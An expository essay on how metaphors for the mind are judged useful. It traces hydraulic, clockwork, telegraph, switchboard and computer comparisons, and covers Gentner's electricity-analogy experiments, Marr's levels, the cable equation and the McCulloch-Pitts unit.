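# Metaphors for the mind and their usefulness: the brain as computer, and the 1980s dispute between symbols and networks

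## What a metaphor for the mind is and how its usefulness can be judged

A metaphor for the mind describes thinking, memory or perception in terms of something more familiar, most often a machine. Writers have compared the mind with clockwork, water driven through pipes, telephone exchanges, digital computers and networks of simple connected units. According to *The Pragmatic Use of Metaphor in Empirical Psychology*, computer metaphors became prominent in psychology in the second half of the twentieth century. In the 1980s, researchers disagreed about which kind of machine to compare the mind with. Some held that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules, and others that it is activity spreading through a network of weighted connections.

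Arguments of this sort are hard to settle partly because "the mind is a computer" can mean several things. One person may use it as a figure of speech, another to summarize a list of correspondences, a third to describe a working simulation, and a fourth as a literal statement.

### From metaphor to theory

Electricity is an easier first example than the mind because physicists know how it works. People say that current "flows" through a wire. This is a metaphor because it describes electricity (the target) in the vocabulary of water (the source). People who talk this way have not yet said which features of water matter.

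An analogy specifies which features of two things correspond. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, set out the correspondences between water and electricity. A pipe stands for a wire, a pump or reservoir for a battery, and a narrow stretch of pipe for a resistor, the component that impedes current. Water pressure corresponds to voltage and rate of flow to current. The relations between these features carry over. Flow rises with pressure and falls as the pipe narrows, so current rises with voltage and falls with resistance. The wetness of water does not carry over, so the dryness of electricity does not count against the analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, still defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike.

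A model is detailed enough to run or calculate with. In a tank with an outlet at its base, the pressure at the outlet is proportional to the height of the water, and the flow is proportional to the pressure. Stacking a second tank on top of the first doubles the height, so the flow doubles. Putting the second tank beside the first, at the same level, leaves the height and flow unchanged, though the water lasts longer. Anyone with two batteries can check that they behave the same way. Some models are physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes engineers who measure water moving through pipes to predict stresses in a planned structure, which works because similar equations govern both.

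Finally, a theory is a general account of the target in its own terms, so a theory of electric circuits doesn't refer to water. For simple circuits, it consists of Ohm's law, I = V/R (current equals voltage divided by resistance), and the rule that as much current leaves any point as enters it. If two identical resistors are connected one after the other, they split the voltage equally, so the current is V/2R, half of what one resistor would pass. If they are connected side by side, each gets the full voltage and passes V/R, so the total current is 2V/R.

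According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones held that people judge an analogy by how similar its source and target are, and a model by how well it makes sense of the data. An analogy between two things that are not very similar can therefore still lead to a good model.

### The untested part of an analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the most widely used account of how an analogy helps research. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* presents it, compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Hesse called the features they share, such as mass, the positive analogy. The negative analogy consists of features they don't share, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of features of billiard balls that nobody has yet checked in molecules, such as their effective target area in a collision.

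New questions come from the neutral analogy. In Hesse's words, on CAUSE's page *Hesse on Models*, "more is known about the analogy than is known about the subject matter", so investigators can take a fact about the source and ask whether it also holds of the target. Often they would not otherwise have thought of the question. Suppose a psychologist compares memory with a storeroom. People put things into both and later get them out, but the head has no shelves. The psychologist can then ask whether finding an item takes longer when memory holds more items, and can start to test this with a word list and a stopwatch.

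An analogy's untested features may well turn out not to match. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it did not fit atoms with more than one electron. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms like tuning forks and searched the light from them for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later explained those spectra in an entirely different way. Although the tuning-fork analogy was wrong, it at least gave researchers expectations that could help them notice surprising findings. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* mentions a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy persists because researchers keep producing data that conform to it.

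### Metaphors that scientists cannot yet do without

Some philosophers regard an analogy as scaffolding that scientists take down when the theory is finished. The water analogy in the circuit example was used this way. Hesse rejected this as a general view, and held that a theory continues to need its analogy because scientists use it to work out how to extend the theory. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that some metaphors are part of the theory itself, and that scientists cannot, at least for the time being, replace them with literal wording. His chapter *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd, 1993; first published in 1979) begins with an older dispute about metaphor in general. On the "comparison view", every metaphor presents some definite similarity that a speaker could state literally. Max Black rejected this view, and held that a metaphor applies to its subject a whole system of associated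 ideas drawn from something else. He thought a metaphor can succeed even if speaker and hearer have no particular similarity in mind.

Boyd extended this open-endedness to scientific metaphors. Some, such as the atom as a small solar system, only help with teaching, since physicists can say what they mean without them. Boyd called others "theory-constitutive", and Cummiskey, in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, builds on the claim that these play a central role in the development of some theories. Boyd's leading examples came from psychology, where researchers said that people "process information" or "encode" an experience in a memory "store". They had no literal wording for these ideas because they did not yet know in which respects remembering resembles storage in a computer. The purpose of their research was to find out.

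Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, replied to Boyd in *Metaphor in science* (1993) and shared much of Boyd's starting point, including the view that a metaphor does not come with a list of the relevant similarities. This claim concerns what scientists can say at a given time, and a metaphor that nobody can paraphrase in one decade may have a technical definition in the next. The claim also does not guarantee that the similarities exist, so a field can depend on a metaphor for its vocabulary and still be wrong about its subject.

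### Flowing water and moving crowds

All this assumes that people reason with their metaphors, but they may reach their conclusions in some other way and borrow the words afterwards. Gentner and Gentner tested which it is. They found that, besides the water picture, people often imagine electricity as a crowd of things moving through passages, where voltage is how hard the crowd pushes and a resistor is a narrow gate. Each picture makes different circuits easy to understand.

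| Circuit, compared with one battery and one resistor | Correct current | Picturing water | Picturing a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series (end to end) | Double | Stacked tanks, twice the height | More push, more movement |
| Two batteries in parallel (side by side) | Same | Tanks at one level, same height | No obvious counterpart |
| Two resistors in series | Half | Two obstacles, less flow | Two gates in a row, fewer get through |
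| Two resistors in parallel | Double | Two obstacles, so less flow (wrong) | Two gates side by side, twice as many get through |

One interviewee pictured pipes and predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, the same person quickly worked out that two gates let through twice as many people as one.

For the first experiment, Gentner and Gentner recruited 36 high school and college students who knew little physics. The students judged whether the current and voltage in each of the four circuits would be greater than, equal to or less than those in the simple circuit, then reported what they had pictured. Seven had pictured a fluid throughout and understood how water behaves; eight had pictured moving objects throughout. The main analysis covered only these fifteen. The fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors,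 and the moving-objects group did the reverse. Neither group was significantly better overall.

The evidence for this neat result is limited. Gentner and Gentner reported the crossover as significant at the 5 per cent level, with F(1,13) = 4.53, but the usual cut-off for groups of this size is about 4.67, so the result is borderline. The students also described their pictures after answering, so some may have chosen a picture to suit their answers.

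The second experiment dealt with the latter problem by teaching students the pictures. Eighteen students each read a one-page explanation based on a reservoir, a pump, or a crowd of mice urged along by a loudspeaker. Students taught the mouse picture did better on parallel resistors, with 93 per cent of their answers putting the current at or above that of a single resistor, against 63 per cent in the two water groups combined. This scoring was lenient, since the correct answer is "above", and on a stricter measure the differences ran the same way but were not significant. The prediction about batteries failed, as students who had learned the reservoir picture were no better than the rest at seeing that two parallel batteries give the same voltage as one.

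Gentner and Gentner then looked at what the students knew about water. The reservoir group had answered only 35 per cent of the questions about flow in combined water systems correctly. Many people imagine that water is strong near the source and weaker further along the pipe, and they make the same mistake about current. The students had applied their beliefs about water to electricity, and many of those beliefs were false. This explanation came after the fact but is plausible, and it applies to minds as well as circuits. People who compare the mind to a computer can draw only on what they already understand about computers.

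These two small studies make it hard to rank metaphors in the abstract, though they cannot establish how metaphor works in science generally. Whether it is more useful to compare electricity to water or to a crowd depends on which circuit someone needs to understand.

### Tests of usefulness

People want a metaphor for the mind to do more than help with four circuits, and it can succeed at one job while failing at another. Asking five questions reveals most of these differences.

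- Does it suggest experiments that nobody would otherwise have run? West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, treat this fruitfulness as a primary reason to go on using a metaphor, and they see no conflict in using several at once. It is a fairly low bar. The tuning-fork picture of the atom would have passed.
- Does it supply mathematics or a working model? The water picture leads to a rule relating flow, pressure and narrowness. A comparison that leads to no calculation or simulation may still be striking, but it is difficult to find out what it commits anyone to.
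- Does it make predictions that can fail? Matassi, Mishra and Martinez (2023), in *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, tie a metaphor's practical value to its predictions and to the soundness of its assumptions. Boyd's open-endedness has a price here. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom West and Travis quote at length, complained that a theorist who speaks only metaphorically can always appeal to some unspecified similarity when the facts are awkward.
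- Does it help anyone to build a device or treat a patient? An engineer can make a good machine out of a mistaken idea about the brain, so success here says rather little about the mind.
- What does it lead people to overlook? Those who picture water tend to miss the extra path that a second parallel resistor provides. Users of a metaphor are badly placed to notice such gaps by themselves, and it often takes a rival picture to expose them. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin makes a similar case for variety in *Commentary: Metaphors We Live By* (2022), which calls a "metaphorical monoculture" a burden.

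None of these is a test of truth. West and Travis point out that the planetary model of the atom is wrong in detail but still useful in elementary teaching. Conversely, comparing the brain's wrinkled surface to a walnut is accurate but teaches nobody anything about thinking. Gomez-Marin says that all metaphors are wrong when people take them literally and useful within their local domain. The first claim assumes an answer to whether the brain is literally a computer, and the second seems too generous, since some comparisons aren't useful anywhere.

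Still, a metaphor's usefulness can be evidence that it is partly true. If a metaphor keeps yielding risky predictions that turn out to be right, we have reason to believe that the relations used to make those predictions hold in the target. This doesn't support the metaphor's other relations. West and Travis worry about metaphors that people come to take as literal fact only because they are repeated, without a record of successful predictions.

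### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the distinction that most later writers use to specify what kind of likeness the mind is supposed to have to a machine. His *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of the book *Vision*, explains the distinction with a cash register.

An explanation at the computational level covers what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds prices, and addition is right because of how a shopping bill should work. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till or on whether they are sorted into separate piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets all these conditions, but multiplication would not, because one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

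The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry "if the sum exceeds 9", a phrase that the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* quotes. A register that worked in binary would perform the same computation by a different procedure. The implementation level concerns the physical mechanism, which is "wires and transistors" in this register and gears in an older one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same procedure as the register, even though the physical mechanism is very different.

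The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr (1976) called them "nearly independent" in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, which presented an earlier version with four levels. In his account, the problem determines the nature of the computation, the hardware limits the available mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both.

Someone who compares the mind with a computer may therefore be claiming a likeness at any of these levels, and each claim needs its own evidence. Brains contain no transistors, but this counts only against a likeness of material. If a child and a cash register reach the same totals, they solve the same problem. To find out whether they also follow the same steps, a psychologist would need further evidence, such as whether the child is slower or makes more mistakes on sums that require carrying. Part of the 1980s dispute was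 over whether networks gave a rival account of the steps of thought or only described the material that carries them out.

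## What clockwork, hydraulic and telephone metaphors revealed and concealed

### Descartes's fountains

In the early 1630s the philosopher René Descartes compared the nerves with the pipes that drove moving statues in royal gardens, referring readers to "the grottos and fountains of our King" (quoted in Daniel Graham, *An Internet in Your Head*, 2021). Water forced through the pipes made the statues strike poses and play music. In his account, a very fine fluid, the "animal spirits", ran from cavities in the brain through hollow nerves into the muscles.

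The Greek physician Galen wrote about animal spirits in the second century, and physicians repeated the doctrine for some 1,500 years without discovering much, partly because nobody said what the spirits were or how they moved a limb. Descartes treated them as something like a liquid, so he could describe a movement step by step. In his account, fire near a foot moves the skin, which pulls a thread inside the nerve. The thread opens a pore in the brain, and spirits flow through it down to the muscles that pull the foot away. This was the first clear account of a reflex, a movement that needs no decision. Descartes exempted only the human soul from this kind of explanation, so people could investigate the rest of behaviour as they would a machine.

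If this account were right, a muscle with no connection to the brain should not move, since no spirits can reach it, and a contracting muscle should gain volume, because fluid has entered it. Anyone could check both by dissecting an animal. The Royal Society (2021) calls this account the "balloonist" theory.

### Swammerdam's frogs

Descartes's manuscript appeared in 1662, after his death, and within five years a young Dutch anatomist, Jan Swammerdam, had done the experiments that undermined it. In Paris in December 1664 he cut the heart out of a living frog, which went on swimming. When he removed the brain, the swimming stopped, which was consistent with Descartes's account. But when Swammerdam stroked the cut end of a nerve with his scalpel, the muscle contracted, although it was no longer connected to the brain. He later got the same result with a single thigh muscle removed from the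 frog with its nerve attached.

A defender of Descartes could have replied that some spirits had stayed in the nerve and that the scalpel squeezed them into the muscle. Measuring the muscle's volume was therefore a better test, since fluid from any source takes up room. When Swammerdam put a muscle in a glass tube and irritated its nerve, its belly thickened until it blocked the tube. But the muscle also became shorter, so looking at it could not show whether its volume had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

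To find out, he sealed a muscle in an airtight syringe with a drop of water in the narrow end. If the muscle swelled, it would push the drop outwards, and if it shrank, the drop would sink. He tried a whole frog's heart first, and the drop sank a long way with each beat. The drop hardly moved when he tried the thigh muscle.

Neither muscle had swollen, which contradicted Descartes. But Swammerdam wrongly concluded that muscles shrink, because he trusted the large effect in the heart and explained away the tiny one in the thigh. A muscle keeps practically the same volume when it contracts, and the heart had probably compressed some air trapped in its chambers.

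Belief in animal spirits outlasted the experiment by decades. Swammerdam's full descriptions did not appear in print until more than fifty years after his death, though many scientists had heard of them. Even Herman Boerhaave, the physician who edited his papers, continued to use spirits to explain how nerves worked. Doctors could at least base a diagnosis on spirits, whereas Swammerdam could only report an unexplained motion along the nerve.

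Swammerdam compared the nerve's action to a tap on one end of a long beam, which a person at the other end feels almost at once, though no material has travelled along the wood. This is closer to the truth than Descartes's fluid, since a nerve impulse is also a disturbance that passes along the nerve. But neither Swammerdam nor anyone else based an experiment on it. By the tests in the previous section, Descartes's metaphor was more useful, even though it was false. It was specific enough to refute by an experiment with a syringe, and the attempt gave physiologists the isolated nerve and muscle, which they used for centuries afterwards.

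Graham thinks more of the hydraulic metaphor has survived. Charles Sherrington, a founder of modern neuroscience, described nerve cells as "valve-like", and channels in their membranes do open and close to let charged particles through. But Descartes probably does not deserve much credit for the likeness, because investigators worked out the channels from electrical measurements, and the word "valve" happened to fit what they found.

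### Clockwork and Leibniz's mill

People who compared living things with clockwork said less about nerves than about how to explain things in general. The central idea, according to UC San Diego's lecture slides *Using Metaphors to Understand the Brain*, is that each part performs its own operation and together the parts produce the activity of the whole. Thomas Hobbes had already suggested that ideas come from minute motions in the head when the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck in 1739. In 1748 the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie called the human body a machine that "winds its own springs".

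The clockwork metaphor has lasted as a guide to research, and biologists still explain a cell by finding out what each part does. But it explained almost nothing about thought. Neither Hobbes nor La Mettrie could say which motions make up the memory of a name, so nobody could show that they had the wrong ones.

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used the image of a mill to object to comparing the brain with a machine, though the image often leads later writers to count him among those who made the comparison. In 1714 he asked readers to imagine a thinking machine so large that they could walk into it, as into a mill. Inside, they would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. *Chinese room*, an encyclopedia entry on a modern relative of this argument, reports that Leibniz found it hard to imagine a perceiving mind built from mechanical processes alone.

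Leibniz's mill objection is weaker than it first appears. A visitor inside a giant adding machine would see only wheels turning, but the machine would still be adding. In Marr's terms, the visitor sees the implementation and has to work out the computation. This answer applies less clearly to conscious perception, which Leibniz had in mind. Philosophers still argue over versions of the mill, but it did not suggest anything to measure.

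### The telegraph and the cable equation

By the mid-nineteenth century, physiologists knew that electricity makes muscles contract and that an active nerve produces its own current. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the nervous system with the telegraph, in which wires carry messages to a central office and instructions back.

Signals travel millions of times more slowly in a nerve than in a telegraph wire, where they arrive almost instantly. Around 1850, Helmholtz measured the speed in a frog by stimulating a nerve close to the muscle and then further away, and dividing the extra distance by the extra delay. He got about 27 metres per second, which means an extra 4 centimetres of nerve delays the signal by about one and a half thousandths of a second. His former student Julius Bernstein later found that the electrical disturbance in a nerve travels at the same speed, which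 was strong evidence that this disturbance is the message.

A more technical part of telegraphy, the theory of undersea cables, fit nerve fibres much better. Engineers who laid these cables found that sharp pulses arrived late and smeared out. In the 1850s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how voltage spreads along such a cable, and later versions of his mathematics allowed for leaks in the insulation. An undersea cable has a conducting core, an insulating layer and salt water outside, and a nerve fibre similarly has salty fluid inside, a thin membrane around it and more salty fluid beyond.

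Let V be the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, at distance x along the fibre and time t. Current runs along the core from higher voltage to lower. If more current enters a short stretch of fibre than leaves at its far end, the surplus must either charge up the membrane or leak out through it. Written as an equation, this is

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

The left side is the surplus that a stretch of fibre receives from its neighbours. On the right, the first term charges the membrane and the second is the leak. The time constant τ measures how slowly the membrane charges. The length constant λ measures how far a voltage spreads. It equals √(r_m/r_i), where r_m is the membrane's resistance to leakage and r_i is the core's resistance to current along it, both for a unit length of fibre. A voltage therefore spreads further in a fibre that is better insulated, or in a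 thicker one, because its core resists less. A fibre four times as wide has twice the length constant.

Suppose an experimenter holds the voltage at one point of a long fibre at a steady value V₀. Nothing changes with time, the τ term vanishes, and the solution is

V(x) = V₀e^(−x/λ)

With a length constant of 1 mm, a voltage of 100 millivolts falls to 37 millivolts after 1 mm and to 14 after 2 mm. After a centimetre, only 0.005 millivolts remain. The fibres from the lower back to the foot are about a metre long, so a passive cable of this kind could not carry the signal to move a toe.

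The fibre solves this problem by renewing the signal along the way. Once the voltage at some point passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in, which drives the voltage to its full height. Current then spreads passively into the next stretch, as the cable equation describes, and brings it to threshold. The impulse reaches the toe as strong as when it started. Its energy comes from differences in ion concentration that the fibre maintains along its whole length, whereas a simple telegraph wire is powered by a battery at the end.

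In 1937 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin found good evidence for the passive part. He blocked a frog's nerve at one place and found that each impulse, though it stopped there, still made the nerve easier to excite for a few millimetres beyond the block. In 1952 Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a full model of the impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. As UC San Diego notes, they borrowed the mathematics of signals in wires. They kept the cable model's description of how current spreads, but replaced its simple leak with the sodium and potassium currents they had measured. From these they calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2.

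Few metaphors for any part of the nervous system have been as successful as that one. But the equation succeeded, with one term replaced, while the picture of a wire passively carrying someone's message did not. People who pictured the nervous system as wiring also had little reason to look for hormones, or for the slow electrical rhythms that couple the activity of nerve cells.

### The telephone switchboard

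A telephone exchange can connect the same caller to different lines at different times. TÜV SÜD's *Genealogy of the brain* mentions this flexibility as what the exchange added to the telegraph. The metaphor suited psychologists who explained behaviour as learned connections between stimulus and response, because learning a habit could be compared to plugging in a new line. Douwe Draaisma's *Metaphors of Memory* (2000) includes a 1929 drawing by the science writer Fritz Kahn that shows the brain as an electrical switching device of this sort.

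Early telephone exchanges had operators who decided which lines to connect, and an explanation of the mind that includes an operator doesn't explain how the operator decides. An automatic exchange avoids this problem, but it only connects calls that come in from outside and passes them on unchanged.

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that the brain is less like a telephone exchange than a map room. In one of the experiments behind this claim, rats learned a roundabout path to food in a maze. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened eighteen straight ones. The most popular path ran close to where the food had been. If the rats had learned only which turn to make at each point, they should not have found a shortcut. The experiment was not decisive, because a lamp near the food may have guided them, but someone who thought of the brain only as a telephone exchange would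 probably not have run it.

### Freud's pressures

Sigmund Freud described the libido as a liquid under pressure that can overflow or drain into a reservoir, and the id as a seething pot, according to Draaisma. This picture makes sense of the idea that a forbidden wish doesn't disappear when a person holds it down, but comes out elsewhere as a dream or a symptom. Freud built a treatment around finding what the patient had repressed.

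Nobody has a unit for this pressure or a way to measure it, so a symptom can always be explained as too much pressure, and the absence of one as pressure the patient contained. Pylyshyn's complaint about theorists who speak only in metaphors applies fully here.

A popular version of the hydraulic picture predicts that angry people calm down if they let off steam. In 2002 the psychologist Brad Bushman tested this with 600 students, whom he first made angry. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some sat quietly. The first group ended up angriest and most aggressive, and those who sat quietly were the least aggressive. This is evidence against the steam-engine view of anger, though not necessarily against Freud's treatment.

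Freud claimed little for any single comparison, writing in a sentence Draaisma quotes that "we are forced to change these comparisons over and over again". One of his less famous comparisons was better than the steam metaphor. He wanted to know how a mind can always take in new impressions and still keep old ones. Neither a sheet of paper nor a slate can do both. His answer drew on a toy called the Mystic Writing-Pad, whose surface wipes clean while the wax beneath keeps the marks. By analogy, perception and memory should be separate systems. That is at least a claim about how the mind is organized, and someone could test it.

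### Ninety years of metaphors in one journal

Famous examples are a poor guide to how ordinary psychologists wrote. Dedre Gentner, who worked on the water and electricity experiments, and Jonathan Grudin therefore counted metaphors in a systematic sample and published the results in *The evolution of mental metaphors in psychology* (1985). The detailed counts here come from their conference version, *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors* (1983). They read every article in the first issue of *Psychological Review* for 1894 and for every tenth year from 1905 to 1975, and noted each comparison of the mind, or some part of it, with something non-mental. They found 265 such comparisons, in 48 of the 68 articles.

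| What the writer compared the mind with | Example | Number | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living being | Ideas that struggle with one another | 23 | Fell sharply |
| The nervous system | Wider ideas that "short-circuit" smaller ones | 16 | Steady |
| Objects in space | Something hiding in the background | 61 | Fell |
| A system with its own laws | A switchboard, a filter or an equation | 80 | Rose from 5 in the first three volumes to become the largest group |

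The other 85 were mostly phrases that people hardly notice are metaphors any more, such as "mental health". Metaphors of all kinds became scarce between 1925 and 1945, when behaviourists discouraged talk about what happens inside the mind, and then returned in greater numbers than before.

Gentner and Grudin suggest that psychologists came to prefer comparisons in which one prediction leads to another. In one of their two examples, from 1894, a writer said that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than the other way, as a fish swims more easily downriver. This comparison leads to no further predictions. In the other, from 1955, the psychologist Frank Restle described learning with the equation θ = r/(r + i), where θ is the rate of conditioning, r the number of relevant features in a problem and i the number of irrelevant ones. With six relevant features and two irrelevant ones,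 θ is 0.75. Adding four more irrelevant features should lower it to 0.5, and an experimenter can check whether learning slows accordingly.

The sample is small and comes from one American journal, and Gentner and Grudin sorted the metaphors themselves. They also warned that they were judging recent metaphors while living in the same period. Even so, a rise from 5 to the largest group is hard to explain by chance. The older kinds of metaphor are still in use. In *Metaphors of mind*, the psychologist Charles Fernyhough (2006) observed that researchers who write about "internal states" still treat the mind as a container.

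### Tools that became theories

Gentner and Grudin counted metaphors but did not trace where each one came from. In *From Tools to Theories*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that many arise when scientists get used to a tool for analysing data and then propose that the mind works like the tool. He also argued that colleagues accept the proposal more readily if they use the tool too.

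Since the nineteenth century, psychologists had held that people hear a faint tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In the 1950s, Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed instead that the listener acts like a statistician choosing between two hypotheses, "noise only" and "noise plus a tone". The two produce overlapping ranges of sensation, so the listener sets a cut-off and reports a tone when the sensation exceeds it. Lowering the cut-off produces more false alarms but fewer misses, so where to put it depends on which error is worse.

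Suppose one listener says "yes" to 90 per cent of the tones and 40 per cent of the silences, while another says "yes" to 70 per cent of the tones and 16 per cent of the silences. If both ranges of sensations follow bell curves of equal width, each listener's two percentages give the distance between the curves. That distance is about 1.5 standard deviations for both listeners, so they hear equally well. The first detects more tones only by saying "yes" more readily, so counting detected tones alone would wrongly suggest that the first has better hearing.

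According to Gigerenzer, researchers did not commonly collect data on both kinds of error until the statistical tool gave them a reason to. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, and they criticized the form of those data.

Harold Kelley's theory of how people explain events is a less flattering case. In 1967 Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes much as psychologists do, by analysis of variance, which separates the effects of several factors. By then about 70 per cent of experimental articles used the technique. Gigerenzer points out that astronomers in the early nineteenth century had used similar tests to throw out suspect observations, while taking their theories for granted. Had Kelley based his theory on their practice, he might have concluded that people trust their theories and doubt their data. Part of what he attributed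 to the human mind was specific to how psychologists used statistics.

In *How to Explain Behavior?*, Gigerenzer (2020) applies the argument to the computer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell argued from the late 1950s that thinking proceeds like a computer program, but most psychologists did not accept this until they used computers themselves, in the 1970s and 1980s. Simon agreed that unfamiliarity with computers had been an obstacle. In the 1960s, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies spent more time debugging and maintaining its computer than using it for research.

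The timing fits Gigerenzer's account, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. Cheaper computers let psychologists run models and compare them with data, which gave them more evidence. Gigerenzer does not claim that the heuristic explains all theories of the mind, and he says it can lead to useful ones. It is most valuable as a reminder to check which assumptions came with the tool.

### Whether the computer is only the latest machine

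The computer may be one more metaphor on this list. The philosopher John Searle wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that "we are constantly tempted to use the latest technology as a model" for the brain. His examples were the switchboard of his childhood, Sherrington's telegraph, Freud's hydraulics and Leibniz's mill. As quoted by the IT History Society, he also says that some ancient Greeks reportedly compared the brain to a catapult. He had used many of the same examples in lectures some years earlier, and a reviewer in The Spectator (1984) replied that people should be free to call the brain a computer if they want to.

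The psychologist Robert Epstein drew a stronger conclusion in *The empty brain* (2016), arguing that people will certainly give up the computer metaphor because they gave up the earlier ones. He takes his history of six metaphors from the writer George Zarkadakis: clay with a spirit breathed into it, humours, automata, electricity, the telegraph and the computer.

This argument generalizes from past failures, but its record of the past is unreliable. It includes Leibniz's mill, which, as we saw, was an argument against mechanism. It also leaves out successes. In 1637 Descartes compared the eye to a camera obscura, a dark chamber in which light from a small hole throws an upside-down picture on the far wall. The eye does form an upside-down picture on its back surface. Because the comparison was right and became part of optics, nobody lists it among the foolish comparisons with technology.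 A list of metaphors that people remember as metaphors will therefore consist largely of failures.

Even the metaphors that failed left something useful. Descartes's account of the reflex outlasted his theory of animal spirits, and the cable equation, which came from telegraphy, is still in use. *Genealogy of the brain* argues that each technological metaphor added something and made new experiments possible, but warns that holding on to a metaphor too tightly limits thought. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2015) concedes that science has a poor record with such comparisons but defends the comparison with computers. If the pattern holds, researchers will probably keep some of what they learned from the computer metaphor and discard the rest. Epstein's conclusion that the metaphor is "not even slightly valid" doesn't follow from the earlier failures.

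Computation also differs from most items on the list because it has a mathematical definition that doesn't depend on any particular machine. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads a symbol, follows a rule, writes a symbol and moves on, and used it to define what any step-by-step procedure can calculate. Electronic computers that stored their own programs came more than a decade later. Turing modelled his device on a person doing a calculation, as UC San Diego notes. Early computing machines also drew on human work. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, inspired by Adam Smith's division of labour, organized people into a system for calculating, and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Computers*, traces Charles Babbage's first computing machines to the same organization of work. So when psychologists compared thinking with computing, they were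 partly comparing it with something already modelled on people calculating.

That makes some resemblance between minds and computers unsurprising, at least for tasks such as long division. It is much weaker evidence about recognizing a face or catching a ball, which people do without writing symbols on paper. If computation is defined independently of any machine, the claim that brains compute does not go out of date with the hardware, but it could still be false. Searle's main argument against the claim did not depend on his list of old machines.

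## Whether the brain is a computer: literally, usefully or misleadingly

### The McCulloch-Pitts unit

Turing defined computation in 1936 but did not offer the definition as a theory of the brain. Seven years later, Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of twenty, did. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they started from the fact that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, just as a statement is either true or false. They therefore treated the firing of a cell as a statement that whatever triggers it has just happened.

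Their idealized cell, or unit, fires one time step after enough of its inputs fire. If each input x is 1 when active and 0 when silent, and θ is the unit's threshold, it fires when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ

unless an inhibitory input is active, which stops it from firing altogether. (McCulloch and Pitts sometimes wrote that the sum must exceed the threshold, which only shifts the numbers by one.) With two inputs, the threshold decides which logical operation the unit computes.

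| First input | Second input | Sum | Output at threshold 2 (AND) | Output at threshold 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With an inhibitory input, a unit can also compute "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts could link such units into a net for any logical combination of recent events, except those that would require a unit to fire when nothing had happened.

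They tried this on an illusion of touch in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays longer. In their net, the person feels heat at time t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t − 3 but not at t − 2. The person feels cold if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. A touch of cold at time 1 alone therefore produces heat at time 4 and no cold. A touch that lasts from time 1 to time 3 produces cold at times 3 and 4, but it also produces heat at time 6, after the object has gone, which doesn't match their description of the illusion. Anyone can find this mismatch with pencil and paper, whereas an error in an explanation based on animal spirits would have been harder to find.

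McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nerve cells are more complicated than their model. They assumed, for instance, that the connections never change, which rules out learning. They argued that a fixed net with loops could be formally equivalent to one that learns, because activity can circulate around a loop and preserve a trace of the past. But they warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

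They also stated, without proving it, that a net with a tape and the means to scan it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, corrects the common belief that the nets could do this without a tape. A net of ten units has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of activity, which limits how high it can count, whereas a Turing machine has an unlimited tape.

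Both the symbolic and the connectionist approach descend from this paper, because it combined two ideas that later researchers separated. Advocates of the symbolic approach kept the idea that thinking consists of logical operations on symbols, and lost interest in nerve cells. Advocates of the connectionist approach kept the idea that simple units, none of which understands anything, can think if they have the right connections. They gave each connection an adjustable weight, so that a unit with two inputs fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, where θ is the unit's threshold. With a threshold of 2 and both weights at 1, the unit computes AND. Raising both weights to 2 makes it compute OR, so a network can learn a new operation by changing its weights.

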